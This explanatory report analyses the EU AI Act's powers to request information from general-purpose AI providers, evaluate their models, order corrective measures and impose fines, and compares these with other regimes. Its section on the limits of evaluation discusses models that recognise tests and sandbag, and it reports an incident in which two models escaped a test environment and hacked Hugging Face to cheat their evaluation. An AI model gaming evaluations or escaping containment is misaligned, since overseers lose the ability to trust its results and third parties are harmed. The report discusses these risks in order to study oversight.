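# Regulators' power to evaluate AI models and order corrective measures: the EU AI Act compared with other regimes

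## What these powers are and whom the EU AI Act supervises

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make these models. Its AI Office carries out the supervision, and the office's acts are legally the Commission's own.

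On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from these companies, access their models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Regulators already had similar powers in other fields. Authorities test cars and order recalls, and bank supervisors examine the models banks use to calculate their risks. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, the Commission already investigates and fines the largest platforms.

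### The four steps of supervision

An authority usually begins by obtaining information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can send a model's provider a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A request takes little effort, but the Commission sees only what the provider chose to measure and write down. Article 92 therefore also allows an evaluation, in which the Commission's own staff or experts it appoints examine the model. If there is a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can order a corrective measure under Article 93. Measures range from an extra safeguard to withdrawal, which stops further supply of the model, or recall, which also takes back or disables what users already have.

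The last step is a fine under Article 101, which can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The maximum is therefore €15 million only for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million.

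Fines also help enforce the earlier steps, so a provider that refuses to cooperate risks one even if nothing is wrong with its model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the rules for models, answering a request for information badly or not at all, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a required measure.

The European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

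### Prior approval and later supervision

Medicines are the standard example of prior approval, since a company may not sell a new drug in the EU until the authorities have examined its trial data and authorised it. The alternative is that companies put products on the market on their own responsibility, and the authority steps in when someone breaks the rules or a risk appears. This gets products to users sooner and spares the authority from judging every product. But the authority may learn of a problem only after people have started using the product, so it needs to be able to find out and act quickly.

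The AI Act relies on later supervision for general-purpose models, and its closest equivalent to prior approval is a duty to notify. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires a provider to tell the Commission within two weeks of its model qualifying for the most capable class, or of learning that it will. The article does not require the provider to wait for a reply.

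Companies reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance, so the European Commission asks them in its guidelines to estimate the total before the run begins and to notify it then if the total will cross the threshold. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model long before the public does. It also encourages informal cooperation during training.

How far the formal powers reach into that period is less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The institute therefore reads the Act as binding only those who place a model on the EU market. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general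 abilities, and expects providers of the most capable models to assess risks from then on. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model in-house also counts as "placing on the market" if the internal processes are essential for a service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Using a model only for a laboratory's own research might not count.

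### General-purpose models and their providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition includes no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The number of operations grows roughly with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of training examples. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

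The rule has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold does count. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

The Act applies to providers that offer a model in the EU, whether as a download or through an API, wherever they are based and even if they don't charge for it. An API is an interface that lets other software call a model on the provider's servers. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and it then has to document only its own changes.

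Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

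Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

### Models with systemic risk

Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal definition is narrower and sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and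 new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A model can enter this class in two ways. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

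A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers them a way to manage a systemic risk that still exists and needs monitoring. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can request a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons.

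The definition is in some tension with the 10^25 threshold, because "most advanced" is a moving standard that the Commission expects to rise as models improve, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, the presumption covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also allow a strong model to be trained with less compute than the threshold, and such a model is covered only if it is designated. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep it in step with the state of the art. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the threshold in the text in force on 27 July 2026 was still 10^25.

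On top of the Article 53 duties, Article 55 requires providers of these models to:

- test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

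The AI Office interprets "serious incident" to include major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice is meant to clarify how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

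Under Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), for example, a provider must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). It must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.

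Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but they prove compliance differently. The Commission mainly checks that signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

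Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards due to replace the Code, will do that.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

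A drawback of supervising signatories more lightly is that the AI Office may examine the companies with the most capable models less closely. The Future of Life Institute expects that the office may have to learn of problems from national authorities, the scientific panel, and companies that build on the models and have a right to complain.

### The timetable

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Under Article 113, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter containing the duties applies from the 2025 date, while the chapter containing the powers to investigate and order measures applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. Article 101, on fines, is specifically excluded from the earlier date. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main rules for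 high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it applies the 2027 deadline to that whole lifecycle. On this reading, a version released in 2026 could still benefit from the extra time if it is built on a model that was on the market before August 2025, but a newly pre-trained model could not.

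### Questions for comparing regimes

An authority can have all four powers on paper and still be weak, for example if it may test a product only after an accident. Seven questions bring out such differences:

- What triggers the power? Some authorities can inspect whenever they like, while others need a suspicion, a complaint or an incident.
- How deep does access go? Testing a model through the interface that customers use is a different exercise from reading its source code or examining its parameters.
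- Who does the testing? It can be the authority's own staff, outside experts or the company under supervision, and the company often knows the product best.
- What can the authority order? Better paperwork is at one end of the range and a recall at the other.
- How fast can it act? Ordinary proceedings can take years, so some laws also allow interim measures, urgent and provisional orders made before the authority has fully examined the case.
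- What hearing and court review does the company get? It matters whether the company can answer before an order takes effect, and whether a court can suspend the order.
- What is the penalty for refusing? A fine that a large company can treat as a running cost will not do much to make it open its models to inspection.

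## How the Commission can obtain information and evaluate a model

Articles 88 to 92 of the AI Act set out who supervises the providers of general-purpose models, who can bring a problem to the supervisor, and when the supervisor may demand documents or test a model. An implementing regulation, a more detailed law that the Commission adopted in July 2026 under a mandate in the Act, specifies the practical terms for testing.

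### Who supervises and who can raise a problem

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products in their country follow EU rules, may ask the Commission to act where their own work requires it, under Article 88 of the AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal).

A national authority examining a high-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants, may be unable to finish because the product runs on another company's model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This route will probably matter little before December 2027, when the postponed rules for such products start to apply.

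Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and with any code of practice they have signed. *Recital 162*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative.

Article 89 also gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain. A complaint must name a contact at the model's provider, describe the facts and explain which rules the provider has broken, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Future of Life Institute considers these companies well placed to spot problems, because they receive technical documentation and know the model better than ordinary users do.

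Downstream providers may still hesitate to complain, since a complaint could sour relations with a supplier they depend on. The European Commission promises confidentiality but doesn't accept anonymous complaints through this channel, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which gives no deadline for acting on complaints. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

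Members of the public have no direct way to complain about models. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about certain AI systems, but not about breaches of model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could instead complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it adds that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice.

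The scientific panel has a faster route, which is to send a qualified alert. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, allows this if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the support of at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60.

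The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Before using them in response to an alert, the Commission must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information could include the raw results of a safety test if the provider's documentation contains only a summary. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and the deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

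The Commission can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel justifies the need. The panel cannot compel a provider to answer, so it would otherwise have to rely on public information and whatever providers chose to share.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The implementing regulation also covers information that a provider shares in real time or near real time, for instance through an API. The Commission decides how the provider shares this information and for how long, and may first ask the provider to propose another method.

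Companies must answer a request for information under Article 91, but the rules for certain AI systems distinguish a "simple request", which the company may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision. Mätzler reports that the AI Office nevertheless titled its first requests to model providers in August 2026 "Simple request for information".

### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds:

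- **Insufficient information.** The AI Office wants to know whether a provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough.
- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model in that class, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

The office must request information before it can evaluate a model for compliance. This power covers any general-purpose model, including one without systemic risk. The office can investigate systemic risk without first requesting information, and the words "in particular" mean that it can begin without an alert.

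The two grounds leave a gap because the scientific panel may issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model that the Commission has not designated as having systemic risk. Before the office can evaluate that model, either it must show that information about compliance is insufficient or the Commission must designate the model. Designation might be quick, but it adds a step in a case that may be urgent.

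The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation but does not need its consent. Before requesting access, the office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This can save time if the provider has already run a suitable test. It can also help the office decide what access to request, since outsiders may not know which tools and model versions the company has internally.

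In its request for access, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. It can do all this before opening formal proceedings that might lead to a fine. The provider gets its main hearing rights only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions only APIs, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* is much more specific. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began to apply.

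Article 2 requires the Commission to specify in its decision the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time).

The regulation lists the forms of access but doesn't explain what each is for. Typical uses would be:

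| Access | What evaluators can do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model questions or tasks and read its answers, as customers do |
| Internal access | Use versions, settings and tools that the provider doesn't offer to customers |
| Source code | Read the software that trains or runs the model, including its filters |
| Model weights, or parameters | Run the model on other hardware, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off |
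| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether filters or other models handle some of the requests |
| System state during use | Inspect or change what the system is working with, such as hidden instructions |

Access "may include but is not limited to" everything the provider's own employees have, so the Commission could ask for more, such as a faster connection than any employee uses or a way to inspect the model that the company has not yet set up for its staff. But the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission might be justified in demanding a model's weights to test whether a thief could remove its safeguards, but hardly to test whether it gives accurate medical information.

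Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A company cannot comply, for example, by opening a connection but making it too slow to use.

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to a model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Providers often record what users send to their models, and if they recorded the Commission's tests too, they could train a model to pass those tests without making it safer in general.

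This could conflict with security. Logs help a provider detect theft, and Article 55 obliges providers to protect models with systemic risk. If evaluators have access to the weights, turning off every log would remove a safeguard while the model is more exposed. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise, such as recording who connects and when, but not what they ask the model.

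### How the rules changed after the March draft

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The law firm CMS pointed to the breadth of the access powers in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and advised providers to engage early. Most of those powers survived. A comparison with the passages that PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes from the draft shows several changes:

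- The draft required the access decision to specify "technical means, components, and conditions". The final text adds tools and a time limit.
- Under the draft, the Commission could make a provider "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text says only "disable".
- The draft included employee-level access in its list. The final text adds the words "but is not limited to", which makes the power explicitly wider.
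- The normal way to choose outside experts was an open and transparent selection procedure. The final text instead uses a call for expressions of interest and allows a standing list.

AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, objected that the clause on employees set "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The objection has some merit, since a company that gives its staff generous access would have to give the Commission more access than a company with strict internal controls. The association proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The final text comes close to this by requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but it keeps the employee clause.

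AI & Partners also complained that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. Articles 2 to 4 of the final regulation do not add a way to do so. A provider can ask for more time under Article 13 if it gives reasons before the deadline, but the Commission decides whether to grant it.

In Uuk (2026), *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the draft as a source of legal certainty and proposed seven changes. It wanted the rules to be strong enough for rigorous and independent evaluations.

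### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It may publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a list of suitable candidates, from which it can choose without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Article 3 of the implementing regulation tells the Commission what to consider when it assesses an expert's independence:

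- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. It could appoint a laboratory that had tested a competitor's model six months earlier if it considered the laboratory independent. A strict ban on such appointments would be easier to defend against accusations of bias, but it might leave too few people to do the work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the staff of the unit that oversees the most capable models.

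Counting past work for the Commission as well is odd, because experience is valuable in a new field and a standing list makes repeat appointments likely. Presumably the aim is to avoid relying on the same evaluators repeatedly.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security protocols throughout the appointment. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

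### AI systems and the question of on-site inspection

The Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-6, from AI systems, such as ChatGPT, which people can use directly. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, also extended the AI Office's responsibility for systems. This extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

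The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority still supervises the assistant.

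The Omnibus makes exceptions for some of the systems whose developer also built the underlying model, where specialised supervisors already exist. These exceptions include AI in products such as machinery or medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to look into it. The office then has four months to say whether it will act.

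For these systems, the AI Office can carry out inspections much like those in competition law. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records and data, question staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it.

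The provisions on general-purpose models do not give the Commission the power to inspect a provider's premises. The nearest equivalent is the implementing regulation's reference to "internal access" and access to hosting infrastructure. Evaluators might need to work at the provider's offices to use that access, for example if the company keeps its weights on machines without an internet connection, but the provider would have to let them in. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, but these provisions do not allow it to force entry, seal a server room or question an engineer on the spot. Supervisors of banks and of some products do have inspection powers.

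It is unclear whether the AI Office could inspect a company over its chatbot and use what it finds against the underlying model. Article 75a restricts the information to the purposes of "this Regulation". On a plain reading, that means the whole AI Act, so this use would be allowed. A provider could reply that the office was using a power over systems to get round the limits of its powers over models. Where the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets specific conditions for a power, it similarly bars the AI Office from avoiding them by relying on a more general one.

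Even a successful inspection would cover only premises in the EU. It may be enough to obtain documents from a European subsidiary, but the research teams and computers behind most leading models are elsewhere.

Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A permanent presence would go well beyond temporary access for one evaluation. The AI Office has also sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

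### Staff, money and contractors

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament these figures before the new powers took effect, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Vacancies or different ways of counting may explain the difference, but both figures suggest a unit of about 40 people.

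A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units had 71 staff at the end of July 2026 and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the total will be about 111. Christoph cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that the Omnibus gives the office more systems to supervise with the same people.

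The Omnibus calls for "adequate human, financial and technical resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But this is in the preamble, which doesn't bind the Commission to a number of staff, and the posts that Politis describes are contract positions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement continued into October.

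Outside contractors add some capacity. A 2025 tender worth €9.08 million asked for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. It had six lots, so the average was about €1.5 million each. Five covered particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
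- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which is developing tests for biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis won a contract on sociotechnical risks (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

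Specialists are already preparing a biological weapons test, so the AI Office doesn't have to design one when a case arises. This makes the staffing problem less severe than it looks from the figure of 36. The Office still needs enough people of its own to decide what to test, check the contractors' work and defend the conclusions against a company that knows its model far better. One or two evaluations at a time seem feasible with the present staff, but regularly testing every new frontier model would be much harder.

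### What an evaluation can miss

Evaluators observe a model in a limited number of situations and infer how it will behave in ordinary use. This inference is unreliable if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. Tests are often recognisable because the companies and people in them are fictional, the instructions are unusually tidy, and the questions may resemble published benchmarks. A model that recognised a test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, and so look safer than it is. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could recognise it every time.

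An incident in July 2026 shows how strongly a test can influence what models do. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that they did this to cheat on their evaluation.

The models went to great lengths to cheat, so evaluators can't assume that a model will simply do the task it is given and ignore the test around it. This differs from a model behaving well because it noticed a test, or hiding a dangerous ability.

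Deeper access could help evaluators. With internal access, they could compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a copy of a real customer's task. With the weights, they could retrain the model to bring out abilities that it doesn't show when someone just prompts it. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let them check that they are testing the version that customers use. None of these methods can prove that a dangerous ability is absent, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one.

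The results also depend on human decisions. Martino Lena argues that with access alone, the AI Office cannot see how providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Two companies could run the same test and reach different conclusions because one stopped testing after a week. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Commission can already request some of this information under Article 91 where necessary to assess compliance, but a common format would make the answers easier to compare.

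### An example: a provider that offers only a public API

Suppose the AI Office wants to test whether a model with systemic risk can carry out cyberattacks on its own. It plans 2,000 tasks, each requiring about 30 requests to the model, or about 60,000 in total. The provider offers access through its public API, which is limited to 100 requests an hour, so the test would take about 600 hours, or 25 days without a break. The API also has a filter that blocks many questions about hacking, so the results would partly measure the filter rather than the model.

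The AI Office could start by requesting the provider's own cybersecurity tests under Article 91, including any results without the filter. If the tests are thorough, an evaluation may be unnecessary. But because the office is investigating systemic risk, it can also go straight to an evaluation under Article 92 after consulting the Board. It might first use a structured dialogue to ask for a higher limit, which the provider may grant without a formal decision.

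If the provider refuses, the Commission can adopt an access decision. Article 2(1) of the implementing regulation allows it to set a minimum throughput, such as 6,000 requests an hour, at which the test would take ten hours. Under Article 2(2), the Commission can demand internal access to a version without the filter, and the provider must remove any limit that materially impedes the test. Under Article 2(3), the Commission can have the provider turn off logs that would reveal the test questions.

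The provider could fairly object if the Commission also demanded the weights, because the access must be appropriate to the test's objectives and a fast, unfiltered API may be enough for this test. The demand would be easier to justify if the AI Office also wanted to know whether criminals who stole the model could retrain it for attacks, since evaluators might not be able to test that through an API.

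## What the Commission can order and how it can fine

When an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to have the model changed or taken off the market. It can enforce its demands with fines under Article 101. The implementing regulation of July 2026 also allows urgent interim measures, although the industry disputes their legal basis.

### The measures in Article 93

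Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- put mitigation measures in place, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so compliance measures will mostly concern paperwork, such as publishing a missing summary of the training data. The Commission can request these measures without first evaluating the model.

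Mitigation measures could include a stricter filter, closer monitoring of users or further training to remove a dangerous ability. The Commission can request them only after an evaluation, so a press report or the provider's own alarming test results would not be enough. The Act doesn't say how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated". Presumably the Commission needs evidence from the evaluation, but not proof that the model will cause harm.

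The text sets no separate condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, so read literally, it makes a filter harder to order than a recall. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission can request a recall "in serious cases", but those words are not in the Act's article. They are probably still a fair prediction, because any measure must be necessary and appropriate, and a recall is hard to defend if a filter would solve the problem. A provider could also argue that recall is only a stronger form of the other measures and shares their conditions, but the article lists recall separately, which weakens that argument.

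### What follows from the omission of Article 55

Compliance measures cover Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists these duties as additional to those in Articles 53 and 54, so a reference to those articles does not include them. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) shows that the power to demand documents, by contrast, names Article 55 explicitly.

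A provider that keeps the parameters of a model with systemic risk on poorly protected servers breaches Article 55, but the Commission cannot request better security as a compliance measure. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before requesting better security. It could also restrict sales, which would not prevent theft of the parameters, or fine the provider. If a provider reports a serious incident too late, a fine is the obvious response, since testing the model would reveal little about the delay.

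Recital 164 in the Act's preamble suggests a wider power. It says that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, without excluding Article 55 (Springlex, 2024). A preamble can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it can't add Article 55 to a provision that lists only two other articles.

There is also a plausible reason for the omission. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, so if compliance measures covered it, the Commission could order mitigation without an evaluation. That would make the legislators' condition for ordering mitigation almost pointless. The narrow reading therefore seems better, even though it leaves the Commission with awkward tools for enforcing security and incident reporting.

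### Whether a provider may ignore a request

Providers have a legal duty to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, even though the word "request" suggests they could refuse. Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine, and Recital 164 calls providers' obligations "enforceable" through such requests.

But the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares Article 93 with the Act's rules for AI systems, under which a national authority must take "all appropriate provisional measures" to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall a system if its operator fails to correct a problem in time. By contrast, a general-purpose model stays available until its provider acts, and Article 93 doesn't let the Commission order the cloud company that hosts the model to act instead.

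### Binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". For example, a provider might promise to keep a biology filter on for all customers and let outside experts test it every three months. This process lets the provider design a remedy that suits its model, and the Commission may get a result sooner.

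Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where the Commission can close a case without finding an infringement if the company offers to change its behaviour. He argues that strong early commitments would show that the AI Office can get results without years of litigation, while vague ones would suggest to providers that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

Commitments are available only for systemic risks, so a provider that has no copyright policy cannot use them to settle the matter.

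The Act is unclear about what happens if a provider breaks a commitment. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a commitment may not count as "requested" because the provider offers it and the Commission only accepts it. Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed fine proceedings if a provider doesn't respect its commitments. If the provider offered the commitment before any proceedings began, the Commission would have to open new ones.

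Article 6(2) also mentions "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", but that paragraph deals only with commitments. This may be a drafting error, or the Commission may regard a binding commitment as a requested measure. Basing the fine on Article 55 would be safer, since a provider that drops a promised safeguard has probably also failed to reduce the risk.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures on three conditions:

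- It has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.
- The case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.
- It has made a prima facie finding of infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach before the Commission has examined the case in full.

The order can keep a model off the market altogether. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) points out that the Commission could disrupt marketing companies' campaigns by suspending a model they rely on.

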